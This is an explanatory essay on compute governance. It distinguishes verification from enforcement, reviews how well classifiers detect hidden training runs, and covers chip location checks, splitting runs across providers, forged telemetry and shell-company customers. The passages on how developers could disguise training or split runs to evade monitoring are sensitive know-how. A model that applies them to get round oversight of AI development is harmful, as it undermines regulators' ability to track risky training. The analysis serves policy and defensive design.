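# Verification and enforcement in compute governance, and acting on information that has not been verified

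## What do verification and enforcement mean in compute governance?

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the hardware it runs on. "Compute" is short for computing power. Developers use it to train an AI model, which involves running enormous numbers of calculations over data, and later to run the finished model for users. Most compute comes from specialised chips, which data centres house by the thousand.

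Nearly all compute governance proposals involve both verification and enforcement. Verification is checking, by an agreed or mandated procedure, whether an identity, workload, location or report is as stated. Enforcement is restricting, stopping or penalising someone, for instance by cutting off their compute, refusing them an export licence or prosecuting them. A regulator may check, find a violation and act, but a government can also act on a tip or an intelligence report that nobody has verified, or confirm a violation and leave the customer's chips running.

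### Why chips and data centres give regulators a hold on AI

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for regulating AI through compute. It compares compute with data, algorithms and skilled people, the other things a developer needs. Anyone can easily copy a published dataset or algorithm, whereas a chip sits in one place and only one user can use it at a time.

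They name four properties that follow from this or add to it. Compute is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in very large buildings that need a lot of power and cooling. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, most crudely by unplugging it from the network. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and each chip has a measurable speed in operations per second. Finally, few firms supply it. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Nvidia then had more than 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors.

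The same authors acknowledge that this has limits. Some small, specialised models could be dangerous despite needing little compute, and better algorithms keep lowering the amount that a given capability requires. Satellite images may reveal a data centre, unless it is underground, but not what is running inside. Somebody with access to the machines has to check that, which is why much of the literature focuses on the companies that operate them.

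### Who the actors are

AI chips may pass through several sellers between the factory and the data centre. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Super Micro or Dell, and others through a few large distributors and a much more scattered group of resellers.

A compute provider is a firm that makes large amounts of compute available to paying customers or to its own AI teams. Examples include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. If the definition left out in-house use, an AI company with its own data centres could escape every rule for providers by declaring that it has no customers. AI developers are the firms that train and deploy models on this compute, and some, such as Google, are also providers.

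The US regulator that comes up most often is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers and enforces export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS can impose civil penalties, while the Department of Justice brings criminal cases. Police, customs and intelligence agencies have no regular role in a provider's checks on its customers, but they collect information about suspected offences for their own purposes, and some of it concerns chips or the people who rent them.

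### The four capacities of a compute provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use compute providers as intermediaries between themselves and AI developers. It notes that other industries already use such intermediaries. Airlines, for example, maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and refuse to let some passengers board. These tasks match, almost one for one, the four "capacities" that the paper gives to compute providers.

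*Security* means protecting the models and data the provider holds, with locks and guards as well as firewalls, so that nobody steals a model or disables a service many people depend on.

*Record keeping* means collecting and storing selected, high-level information about who uses the infrastructure and how much. Providers already do much of this for billing. The records help governments follow trends in AI development, link an account to a real person or company, and reconstruct events after an accident.

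*Verification* requires the provider to actively check that customers are who they say they are, that a job is of the kind they declared, or that the total compute they reported is right. The provider can do some of this from billing and network data without reading the customer's code. Heim and colleagues suggest occasional spot checks for less risky activities and continuous monitoring for riskier ones.

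The paper defines *enforcement* as restricting or limiting compute access for customers who do not comply. A provider could refuse to start a large training run until the developer shows that it has notified the government, or slow down a suspicious job while somebody investigates. Cloud companies can easily close an account and routinely do. Blocking one particular model is harder, because the provider would currently have to look at the customer's code or data to recognise it.

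Reporting is a duty to pass information to government. It is separate from the four capacities, and a provider can exercise any of them without it. For example, a provider can store logs for years and check its customers every day without sending anything to anyone. Heim and colleagues think that in many cases it should hand information over only when an authority has a warrant or some other existing legal power. In other cases, such as a very large training run, the law might require the provider to report unprompted. An overview diagram in the paper blurs the distinction slightly by giving reporting a violation as an example of what a provider might do under enforcement.

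Much of the enforcement role was still a proposal when Heim and colleagues wrote. Their case study was Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The order and its draft rules let the government make a provider limit an account only where foreign customers had a pattern of malicious cyber activity. They found no explicit authority that required a provider to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might do harm later, and none of these powers covered risks from domestic developers. The US government revoked the order in January 2025, as Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Providers can still enforce their own terms of service without a statute.

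### The claim that the two should stay distinct

Having set out the capacities, Heim and colleagues say that enforcement works best in conjunction with verification, because a provider that detects a violation can act on it promptly. They then write that "it is crucial to keep these two capacities distinct", and support this with two observations:

- Enforcement can rest on information beyond what the provider has verified. Their example is intelligence from law enforcement agencies.
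- When verification does turn up a violation, the response may be something other than restricting the customer's compute.

The paper covers this in a single paragraph at the end of its discussion of enforcement. The paragraph describes two ways the capacities can be separated but gives very little argument for keeping them separate, so the reasons have to come mostly from elsewhere.

The examples also don't fully support the claim. To illustrate responses other than restricting compute, Heim and colleagues list cutting the customer off completely and reporting it to the authorities, switching off only the offending workload, reducing the amount of compute available, and fining the customer. Most of these restrict compute, and only the report and the fine clearly do not. The list does show that responses to a confirmed violation can vary in severity.

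"Distinct" is ambiguous here too. It could mean that checking and punishing are different acts, each needing its own justification, or that different people should perform them. The first reading is safer, since the paper assigns both to the same provider. The paper also doesn't hold consistently to its own definition, in which enforcement falls on "non-compliant customers". A few lines before the key paragraph, it allows a provider to limit workloads that merely raise red flags, pending further investigation, which means acting on suspicion before anyone has established non-compliance.

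### Other authors draw the lines elsewhere

Sastry and colleagues published a month before Heim and colleagues, with three authors in common, but divided the field into *visibility* (knowing who is developing and using AI, and how), *allocation* (steering compute towards some actors and projects and away from others) and *enforcement* (preventing or responding to violations of rules). They have no separate category for verification, and they put both cloud companies' checks on customers and their reports to regulators under visibility. They say that they arrived at the scheme by trial and error and that its parts overlap. For example, withholding compute from a developer that broke the rules uses allocation for enforcement.

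A larger difference appears in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for a worldwide mechanism to halt very large training runs. It distinguishes *governance*, *enforcement* and *verification* by analogy with tax. Governance is writing the tax code. Enforcement can be proactive, as when an employer withholds payroll tax before paying the worker, or reactive, as when the state collects arrears. Verification is the later audit. Under this scheme, checking a customer's identity before renting out chips is proactive enforcement, and verification is an "after-the-fact process" of audits, inspections and reviews.

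Even within that paper the usage shifts, and a check on who the customer is can fall under governance, enforcement or verification. Its detailed discussion of customer checks puts the rule requiring identity checks under governance, and puts logging customers' use and turning away anyone unverified under enforcement. Verification there mostly means the regulator inspecting the provider's files to see whether it did the checks properly, but it also includes comparing customers' identities with global watchlists to flag unauthorised users.

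In another classification, Ansari sorts twenty mechanisms into *monitoring*, *verification* and *enforcement*. He puts customer identity checks under monitoring and reserves "verification" for ways of proving that a claim about compliance is true.

| Authors | Main categories | Where an identity check falls | Where cutting off compute falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heim and colleagues | security, record keeping, verification, enforcement | verification | enforcement |
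| Sastry and colleagues | visibility, allocation, enforcement | visibility | enforcement, by way of allocation |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | governance, enforcement, verification | mainly enforcement | enforcement |
| Ansari | monitoring, verification, enforcement | monitoring | enforcement |

All four sources largely agree about cutting off compute, but they disagree about what to call the checking, and this changes what it means to enforce without verifying. As Al Ramiah and colleagues use the terms, enforcing without verifying is routine, as when employers withhold tax before any audit. For Heim and colleagues, it means acting against a customer on grounds that did not come from the provider's own checks, which is much more contentious.

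Under some definitions, intelligence could itself count as verification, and there would be no distinction between acting on intelligence and acting on verified information. Avellar and Grunewald define verification as the process of obtaining information that determines "with a high degree of ..." whether someone has violated export controls. This definition specifies only the result, so a sufficiently good informant might meet the standard. They do keep enforcement separate. Their mechanisms only detect violations, and they want a follow-up investigation before any penalty. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, go further. The possible verification systems they considered include one that relies only on whistleblowers and another that only intelligence agencies carry out.

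Heim and colleagues' claim is meaningful only if "verification" refers to a procedure. Verified data is data that has passed the checks a given regime requires. Anything that reaches an enforcer by another route, such as a tip, a customs record, a press report or an intercepted message, is outside information. These labels don't measure reliability, since an intercepted message may be far better evidence than a form that a customer filled in and a clerk approved.

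### One customer, four cases

Tarnbrook, an invented AI developer, rents several thousand chips from a cloud provider. The law where it operates requires developers to notify the government before any training run above a compute threshold. Tarnbrook has told the provider that it is training several small models, each well under the threshold.

**Verified and acted on.** The provider adds up the chip-hours, looks at which machines are exchanging data, and concludes that Tarnbrook is training one large model. It asks for proof that Tarnbrook notified the government. There is none, so the provider suspends the job and informs the regulator.

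**Verified and not acted on.** The provider makes the same finding, but the run crossed the limit only in its last few days, after a change of plan. The regulator accepts a late notification, sends a warning letter and lets the job finish. Here, "not acted on" means that the compute stays on, even if the regulator sends a warning. The compute could also stay on for a worse reason, which is that no law gives anyone the power to stop the run.

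**Acted on without verification.** This time the provider's checks show several small models, as Tarnbrook declared. Then the police tell the regulator that an informant inside Tarnbrook says the company is passing its access to a firm on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of parties to whom exports need a licence, which is often refused. The regulator orders the provider to suspend Tarnbrook's account, although nobody has verified the informant's claim. The provider's results don't contradict the claim, because the checks measured the size of the training runs, not who benefits from them.

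**Neither verified nor acted on.** An anonymous email accuses Tarnbrook of the same thing. The provider has no procedure for such messages, the police never see it, and the chips keep running. Most cloud customers would also go unchecked and face no action, because Heim and colleagues would exempt those who use little compute.

Whether Tarnbrook did anything wrong is a separate question, and either the provider or the regulator may be mistaken about it. The anonymous email may be true, or the informant may have made up the allegation because of a grudge. If it was made up, the suspension is a false positive, an action against a company that was complying.

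## What can verified data show, and what does it miss?

Tarnbrook's provider could measure the size of its customer's training runs but could not tell who benefited from them. Other verification methods are similarly limited. Each checks something fairly narrow, such as a power reading or a passport, and someone then infers from it the fact that the rule is about.

Heim and colleagues rated the feasibility of four kinds of check in 2024. Regulators can also check the hardware itself by inspecting it on site or by measuring how quickly it responds to a signal.

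| Method | Measurement | Inference | Rating by Heim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | documents, payment details, login data | which person or company is the customer | likely feasible for large customers |
| Workload classification | chips rented, power draw, network traffic | whether the job is training or inference | likely feasible for large workloads |
| Compute accounting | chip-hours, chip activity | how many operations the customer performed | feasible |
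| Code and data check | the software, model or data | whether a declared property is true | not possible without seeing code or data |
| End-use check | chips present on the day of a visit | whether the declared user still has them | none |
| Location check | delay of a signal | how far the chip can be from a known point | none |

### Identity checks

A provider compares what the customer submits (legal names, official documents, bank and tax details) with other records and with data from the customer's activity, such as the IP addresses and time zones it logs in from. If these match, the provider infers that the account belongs to the person or company named on it. Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of this information.

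A customer can also pass with genuine documents. A shell company has a real registration and a real bank account, so the check correctly identifies the company but not its owner. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, raises this problem. It suggests that, because few entities want large amounts of advanced compute, a government team could investigate and spot-check companies itself.

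Heim and colleagues draw a stronger version from banking, where banks may commission intelligence reports on the "beneficial owners" of risky customers, meaning whoever ultimately owns or controls the customer. If a compute regime required such reports, their contents would count as verified data, even though investigators would gather them much as police gather intelligence.

The error rate of identity checks is hard to measure because a provider learns that it accepted a false identity only if someone later exposes the customer. The statistics therefore omit deceptions that are never exposed.

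### Training or inference

Rules that require notice of large training runs depend on telling training apart from inference, which means running a finished model. The crudest method uses only the rental record. Heim and colleagues point out that a customer who asks for tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast internal network is much more likely than others to be planning a large training run. A more precise method uses a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to recognise each kind of job in the data.

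Earlier classifiers had reached about 95 percent accuracy at telling AI workloads apart across ten model designs. Heim and colleagues doubted that this accuracy would carry over to commercial data centres, because the earlier researchers had mostly run standardised jobs on a few kinds of hardware. They also thought even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

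*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports a larger test. It used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power draw, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. None of these reveals the customer's code or data. The test covered 1,404 runs on nine chip models, with at most eight chips working together. A classifier used 30 seconds of readings to decide whether a chip was training a model, and it was right 98.2 percent of the time. It missed about 1.1 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other activity.

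Because most jobs are not undeclared training runs, that false-positive rate could make most flags wrong. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 jobs, ten of them undeclared training, and judges each from one 30-second sample. It would catch nearly all ten, but it would also flag about 30 of the other 990, so about three in four flags would be wrong. Watching each job for longer should help, although a job that resembles training in one sample may well do so in the next. Rahman and Tajdari note that the classifier's threshold is adjustable. A regulator looking for covert training would accept more false alarms than a provider that wants to keep its customers.

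Over five rounds, they also designed ways to disguise training as something else, then retrained the classifier to recognise them. Its accuracy on new kinds of disguise averaged 95.2 percent, but detection of a new disguise fell to between 43 and 87 percent when the evader knew the classifier's inner workings. The classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of disguises that spread training over several chips. This is encouraging for large training runs, although those use tens of thousands of chips, far more than the eight tested.

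Training is hard to hide because it takes more computation than inference on the same text. The model first processes the text as it would in inference. Training then works backwards to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the first step. An evader can spread out this extra work or do less of it, but either option slows the training.

All these results assume that the readings are genuine, but whoever controls the machine's software could forge them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) therefore measured from outside the machine, using a probe clamped around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering seventeen AI models and twenty-five tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and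 non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including for models that were not in its training data.

Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four disguises, each of which slowed training by between 28 and 69 percent. The classifier caught three of them at least 99 percent of the time without having been trained on that disguise. It caught the fourth only 48 to 88 percent of the time, but detection rose to at least 98 percent when they added a rule that checks for a brief dip in power when the model's parameters update.

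The recordings were somewhat easier to classify than those from an inspection might be, because every training sample contained at least one complete update, and five seconds taken from a real run might not. The method also requires physical access to the chips and, according to the paper, probably a regulator's continuous presence on site.

### Counting compute

Compute accounting estimates how many operations a customer performed, whatever the job was. The simplest estimate multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the hours of use and an assumed utilisation (the share of peak speed the chips reach). Billing records contain most of these figures, and Heim and colleagues judge the records very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. A more precise estimate uses counters inside the chips, memory traffic or power consumption. Power consumption is not simply proportional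 to computation, so the provider has to calibrate power-based estimates for each device.

Much of the uncertainty in the simple estimate comes from utilisation. Assuming 40 percent utilisation when the true figure is 34 percent overstates the total by about 18 percent. An error of that size rarely matters when the total is far from a threshold, but it can change whether a total near the threshold appears to exceed it.

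The total is also only an upper bound on the size of any single job. A customer who performed 10^25 operations may have trained one large model or twenty small ones, or may have spent most of the time serving users. The provider needs workload classification as well to distinguish these cases.

### Code and data

Some rules depend on the content of a computing job, such as whether a developer trained on biological data or ran a required safety test. Reading the customer's files would reveal this, but Heim and colleagues reject it as a routine method because providers promise not to look at customer data except to maintain their systems or when legally compelled.

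Some proposals rely on confidential computing. Many recent chips, including Nvidia's H100, contain a protected area that can run a program without the data centre's operator seeing the contents. The chip uses a key built into the hardware to sign a statement of which program it ran, and the provider or regulator checks the signature. A developer could use this to prove that an agreed test ran on its model and produced a certain score, without handing over the model. The signature would not by itself prove that the developer later deployed the same model.

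As of 2024, nobody had fully validated such methods in production. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, some forms are already possible but unlikely to withstand every state-level attacker. The brief says estimates for hardware that rival states could trust range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to the view that such hardware is impossible.

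*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states cannot yet verify an agreement regulating what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort.

### Checking the hardware itself

An end-use check is a visit or inquiry to confirm that the declared user has the exported goods and is using them as declared. Officials can do one before granting a licence, to see whether the buyer exists and plausibly needs the chips, or after delivery, to see whether the chips arrived and are still there. In a visit after delivery, the inspector compares serial numbers on the machines with the shipping records.

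The inspector seldom checks every chip, so the result depends on sampling. If 100 chips out of 1,000 have disappeared and the inspector checks 20 serial numbers at random, there is about a 12 percent chance that all 20 chips are present. With 50 serial numbers, the chance falls below 1 percent. These probabilities don't apply if the host chooses which racks to open or brings in substitute machines for the inspection.

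Even an honest inspection shows only what was at the site on the day of the visit. It does not show who uses the chips, because customers can log in from anywhere in the world while the chips stay in place.

A location check can run continuously and without a visit. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 4 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most about 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than about 400 kilometres away. For a server in Singapore, that rules out mainland China but not Malaysia.

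A quick reply proves that a chip is near the server, but a slow one may come from a distant chip or from a nearby chip on a congested network. A delay of 40 milliseconds allows for a distance of 4,000 kilometres, a range that includes both Shanghai and Singapore, so a useful scheme needs many servers close to where the chips should be. Someone who has moved a chip can add delay but cannot remove it, so they would have to extract the chip's key to make it seem nearer.

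The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists chip location among the things inspectors can verify now or will be able to verify soon. Rahman and Tajdari point out that knowing where chips are is not enough unless the regulator also understands what they are doing.

### One training run, five providers

Each of these checks may work as intended and still miss a large training run if the developer splits it among several providers. Heim and colleagues call this structuring, by analogy with breaking up a bank deposit to stay below a reporting limit.

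The calculation below uses two real thresholds. The first comes from a US export rule of November 2026, which requires a licence for certain foreign customers when computing capacity exceeds 12 million aggregate TPP, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,824. The second threshold comes from the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

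- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips.
- 758 chips × 989 trillion ≈ 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second at peak.
- At 40 percent utilisation, about 3.0 × 10^17 operations per second.
- Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, about 2.3 × 10^24 operations.

A provider renting out 758 H100s for three months would therefore see less than a quarter of the EU threshold, and the capacity would be just under the US threshold. If the developer had the same arrangement with five providers, the total would be about 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold.

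The figure of five providers depends on the assumed speed of each chip. Heim and colleagues estimate elsewhere that 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 percent utilisation. That implies a lower speed per chip, at which the developer would need eight providers. But an H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers while its TPP stays the same, so a developer who could train entirely in that format would need only three.

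Dividing a training run between sites used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange data constantly. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) finds that newer algorithms, which need much less communication, make it significantly more feasible, but expresses uncertainty about how likely anyone is to try. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, which is small by the standards of leading developers.

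The usual proposal is pooled reporting, in which each provider would send its customers' identities and compute use, in a standard format, to a common point where each customer's use could be added up. Egan and Heim proposed such an exchange in 2023, and Heim and colleagues suggest designing it so that providers don't expose confidential details to one another. They also want providers to report each customer's rate of compute use as well as the total, since the combined rate may show early how much compute a run will use.

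Pooling depends on the identity check, because five shell companies set up by one developer would otherwise look like five customers. It also covers only the providers that take part, and a developer could choose a provider in a country that doesn't take part.

A combined total above the threshold still doesn't prove that the customer did a single training run. A company with five unrelated projects would produce the same figures as one that had split the training of one large model five ways. Traffic between the sites might help to distinguish the two cases. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests monitoring it, but warns that an evader could probably mask the pattern. On their own, the pooled figures would give good grounds for asking the customer to explain, but not for much more.

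### Undeclared sites and diverted chips

Verification covers only the providers, customers and chips inside the scheme. If a company secretly builds a data centre, no provider counts its chip-hours. If somebody diverts a chip to another country, its serial number stays registered to the declared buyer until an inspector checks.

Better technology could close part of this gap. If chips had to respond to regular location checks, a missing or slow response would raise suspicion, although a broken chip would raise the same suspicion. A missing response also would not show where the chip had gone. Chips already sold without the necessary features would not be covered, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board expects that it will take a few years to develop advanced on-chip methods and deploy them across enough of the world's compute.

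Governments can use satellite images and intelligence operations to learn about undeclared sites. Harack and colleagues call this unilateral verification because it doesn't require the other state's cooperation. They think these methods can reveal broadly what a state is doing, such as investing in chips and power supply, but few details of the computing itself.

Technical progress may also widen the gap. Harack and colleagues deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that training spread over many sites will become nearly as efficient as training at one site, so verification would have to cover small data centres too. Ansari cites Mueller's more radical argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure, which Mueller considers unrealistic at best. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical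 position in the literature and accepts that large training runs could become much harder to detect physically within a decade.

Mueller's conclusion seems too strong for now. A regulator that can see most large clusters learns a lot even if it misses some, and the divided training that Ansari describes has so far produced only fairly small models. But a clean record across all declared sites doesn't show what is happening at undeclared ones.

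### Intent, ownership and plans

Even accurate measurements cannot reveal some facts. A power reading may show that a customer is training a model, but not whether the model is for designing medicines or weapons. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that outside meters cannot verify the internal details of a computation. The board also considers current techniques for examining a model's inner workings inadequate for reliably verifying those workings to another party.

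Confidential computing could expand what can be verified by proving which data went into a model or which tests it passed. That would help with rules about data or tests, but it would not reveal what the developer intends to do with the model, since the same data and code can serve several purposes.

Better chips can't establish ownership, which is a legal and financial fact. Company registers, disclosure rules and the sort of investigation that Egan and Heim recommend would help. But an undisclosed agreement, such as the one the informant alleged at Tarnbrook, may not appear in any register, and might be known only to the people who made it and anyone who overheard them or read their messages.

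Plans are the hardest to verify because there is nothing yet to measure. A provider can often foresee the scale of a job from a reservation, since booking thousands of chips suggests a large training run, but the reservation doesn't show whether the customer will pass its access to somebody else next month.

### Facts that arrive too late

A check may return the right answer too late to be useful. In the five-provider example, the combined run performs about 1.3 × 10^23 operations a day and crosses the EU line on day 78 of 90. If the providers pooled their figures every 30 days, the report on day 60 would show 7.8 × 10^24 operations, still below the line. The next report would arrive on day 90, when the training was over.

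Technology can greatly reduce this kind of delay. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was nearly as accurate with 5 seconds of readings as with 30, so the measurement is quick. Daily pooling would detect that a customer had crossed the threshold within a day or so. If the providers also reported the rate of use, a regulator could see in the first month that the total would cross the threshold by the end of the third. It would then be acting on a forecast, which would be wrong if the customer stopped early. Chips that disable themselves at a set limit would remove the remaining delay, but they would also combine the check and the penalty in one step.

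Faster measurement helps less against physical diversion. An end-use check may find empty racks months after the chips have left. A location check might detect the move within hours, but it would not bring the chips back. To prevent the loss, someone has to act before the shipment leaves, when the evidence is usually doubts about the buyer or a tip.

### Falsified records

The last kind of gap arises when someone tampers with the data so that a false record passes the check. A dishonest operator could invent chip readings, or record those of a permitted job and replay them while a hidden job runs. Gargiulo and Kulp observe that no improvement to the classifier would let it detect such a forgery, because it receives only the readings.

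The remedy is to protect the measurements on their way to the regulator. Rahman and Tajdari set out three requirements. The monitoring software must read the chip's counters through a path that the operator cannot alter. The chip must sign each reading with a key in its hardware, in a way that reveals whether an old reading has been sent again. There must also be proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring software with a more lenient version. An independent power probe adds a source of data that the operator's software does not control, if the regulator can protect the probe.

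These measures could make machine records much harder to forge, though a state with physical possession of the chips might still be able to do it. They do little to verify statements that people make. A signature proves that a declaration reached the regulator unaltered, but not that the customer told the truth. It also doesn't show whether company papers were forged or an inspection was staged.

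The provider itself may falsify the record. Heim and colleagues consider this risk unusually high where the provider and the AI developer are the same firm or close partners, because both gain from rapid progress and could agree on a false report. They recommend extra outside scrutiny in such cases and suggest a whistleblower scheme so that employees could report what their company conceals in its records.

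## Why keep the two capacities separate?

An employee who reports that a provider has falsified its records gives the regulator information that the provider's own checks would never have revealed. Whether the regulator can act on the report depends on how closely the rules tie enforcement to verification. Under the tightest arrangement, the regulator must impose a sanction whenever a check fails and cannot impose one for any other reason. Heim and colleagues reject this arrangement and make two observations against it. Other arguments against it concern measurement error, trust, and the danger of a corrupted checker.

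"Separate" can also mean different things:

- Separate functions: a sanction needs its own decision and its own grounds, even if the person who ran the check makes that decision.
- Separate staff: one team runs the check and another team in the same organisation decides on the sanction.
- Separate institutions: one organisation, such as a provider, runs the check and another, such as a regulator, decides.

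Separating verification and enforcement as functions takes few resources, but putting them in separate institutions requires a stronger argument because each institution needs its own budget and the two need a way to pass information between them.

### Violations that escape the checks

Hidden owners, undeclared data centres and forged readings don't show up in verified data, so a regulator that could act only on verified facts could not punish anyone for them, even after an informant had reported them in detail. A developer who knew this would have good reason to spend money on defeating the checks.

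This argument from coverage requires that some violations escape verification and that some of those come to light in another way. The gaps in existing checks establish the first premise. The second holds if police, customs officers or informants even occasionally uncover a violation that verification missed.

The best objection is that a tip could lead to a check instead of a sanction. Heim and colleagues describe a similar approach, in which a regulator with credible evidence that someone has trained a sophisticated model could ask providers to run particular checks, much as a tax office selects returns for audit. Only the result of the check could then justify a sanction, which would protect customers against malicious informants.

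That seems the right default, but it fails when no available check can settle the question, as with the informant who said Tarnbrook was passing its access to a listed firm, or when the chips will be on an aeroplane before anyone can inspect them. Coverage therefore justifies a power to act on outside information in such cases, but not skipping checks that would have worked. It requires the two functions to be separate, but one official could perform both, weighing the provider's results and the informant's claim.

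### Choosing a response

A count of chip-hours may show that a customer trained a large model without giving notice, but not whether the customer misread the rule or hid the run, whether it has done this before, or whether stopping the job would interrupt a service that other people rely on. These facts should affect the response, so the count alone isn't enough to decide it.

A late notice like Tarnbrook's might deserve a warning, and a repeated failure might deserve a fine. A regulator might reduce the allocation of a customer that keeps exceeding its limit, cut off a customer that is still training a forbidden model, and refer a suspected smuggler to prosecutors. There is a strong case for leaving these options open when one rule covers both trivial and serious violations, though the case is weaker when a rule is so narrow that almost every breach is serious.

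Discretion over penalties can weaken deterrence. If checks catch 60 percent of violators and the regulator fines every violator caught $10 million, a developer considering a violation faces an expected fine of $6 million. If the regulator gives half of those caught only a warning, the expected fine falls to $3 million.

A published scale of penalties would limit this loss. In one of Heim and colleagues' diagrams, the provider takes "predefined actions" when it identifies a violation, so customers could know the consequences in advance. But the more exactly the scale fixes the penalty, the closer the system comes to automatic enforcement.

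### Uncertain measurements

In the earlier example of a provider with 1,000 jobs, about three in four of the classifier's flags were wrong. Such flags are good enough for deciding which customers to ask about their work, since a question is only a minor inconvenience to an honest customer, but they are far too unreliable to justify closing accounts.

The more harm a mistaken action would do, the more certainty it requires. If a classifier's flag triggers a sanction directly, the provider has to either punish many innocent customers or make the classifier less sensitive and miss more violations. If sanctioning is a separate decision, the provider can keep the classifier sensitive and gather more evidence before doing anything drastic. This argument is convincing for noisy checks, but it matters less for checks that are almost always right, such as comparing serial numbers, because the same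 result may be reliable enough both to flag a violation and to sanction it.

The second decision takes time, however. The training run split among five providers crossed the EU threshold on day 78 and finished on day 90. If a regulator heard about it on day 79 and took two weeks to decide, the decision would come three days after the run finished.

The provider can reduce the damage by temporarily slowing the job, which Heim and colleagues compare to a bank flagging a transaction for review. This imposes a small penalty based on weak evidence, so it's defensible only if the review is quick and the provider can easily restore full speed.

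### Access and trust

Checkers often depend on people's cooperation. A customer may share technical data, or an employee may speak frankly, more readily with someone who can't punish them. If so, removing the checker's power to punish would improve the information that enforcement relies on. The same argument comes up in debates about nuclear inspectorates.

For compute, the idea that customers disclose more to a provider that can't cut them off is mostly conjecture, and nobody appears to have tested it. Most customers presumably care more about whether they will be penalized than about who penalizes them. If a checker immediately forwards every finding to the police, customers have little reason to trust it more than they trust the police.

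To earn extra trust, the checker might have to keep some findings to itself or let customers correct small violations in private. Findings could then accumulate without anyone acting on them, which a duty to respond would help prevent. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which has passed the US Senate, would require a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible whistleblower report and an update to the whistleblower every 30 days, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Lawmakers could set similar deadlines for findings from routine checks, requiring an investigation but not a penalty, so that the choice of response stays open. But customers who knew that every finding led to an investigation might become guarded again.

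### Broken or captured checkers

A checker can produce false results because of a software fault, an intrusion, or an operator with something to gain. If its output triggers the sanction directly, whoever controls the output also controls the sanction. A hacker could shut down a competitor's training run by forging the readings, and a provider could protect its best customer by falsely reporting compliance.

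Sastry and colleagues think cloud companies should ideally not decide who gets conditional access to large amounts of compute, because the companies profit from granting too much access. Regulatory mandates would govern the decision, and the companies would carry it out. This divides enforcement into deciding and executing, and only the deciding has to happen outside the company.

A separate decision-maker also needs some independent way to judge. If a regulator approves whatever the provider recommends, it will repeat the provider's mistakes. If the provider reports nothing, the regulator can act only on what it learns elsewhere.

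Sastry and colleagues also discuss a more elaborate safeguard, multiparty control, in which chips would start a very large job only after several parties had signed it cryptographically. They compare this to permissive action links, which require more than one authorised person to unlock a nuclear weapon. This could stop one reckless or corrupt party from acting alone. But Sastry and colleagues warn that giving every party a veto could concentrate enormous power and block desirable projects.

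Dividing the work can blur responsibility. If the regulator wrongly suspends Tarnbrook, the provider can say it only supplied data, and the regulator can say it relied on that data. The law could make the provider answerable for the accuracy of its measurements and the regulator for the decision. Even then, if the measurements were accurate but misleading, neither organisation would regard the mistake as its own.

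### The case for automatic enforcement

A separate decision about enforcement is of little use if it comes after the harm or if the regulator cannot reach the violator. Sastry and colleagues therefore explore "technically-enabled" enforcement, in which the hardware or its software prevents a forbidden use or responds to it automatically.

Proponents of building enforcement into chips see several advantages. The controls stay with a chip wherever it goes and whoever owns it. Automated enforcement could make penalties much more likely to take effect and reduce the need for costly physical enforcement. It could also be more selective than current export controls, which target countries and organisations because governments can't reliably monitor what buyers do with their chips. As a result, those controls also block harmless research. If a chip prevented only certain workloads, its owner could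 continue with everything else.

One option is to limit how fast chips can communicate outside a small, authorised group. Chips within a group could work together at full speed, but nobody could efficiently combine many groups for a large training run. The limit would not require finding that anyone had done wrong. Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt that it would work for long, because researchers at DeepMind have shown that large-scale training can work with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously required.

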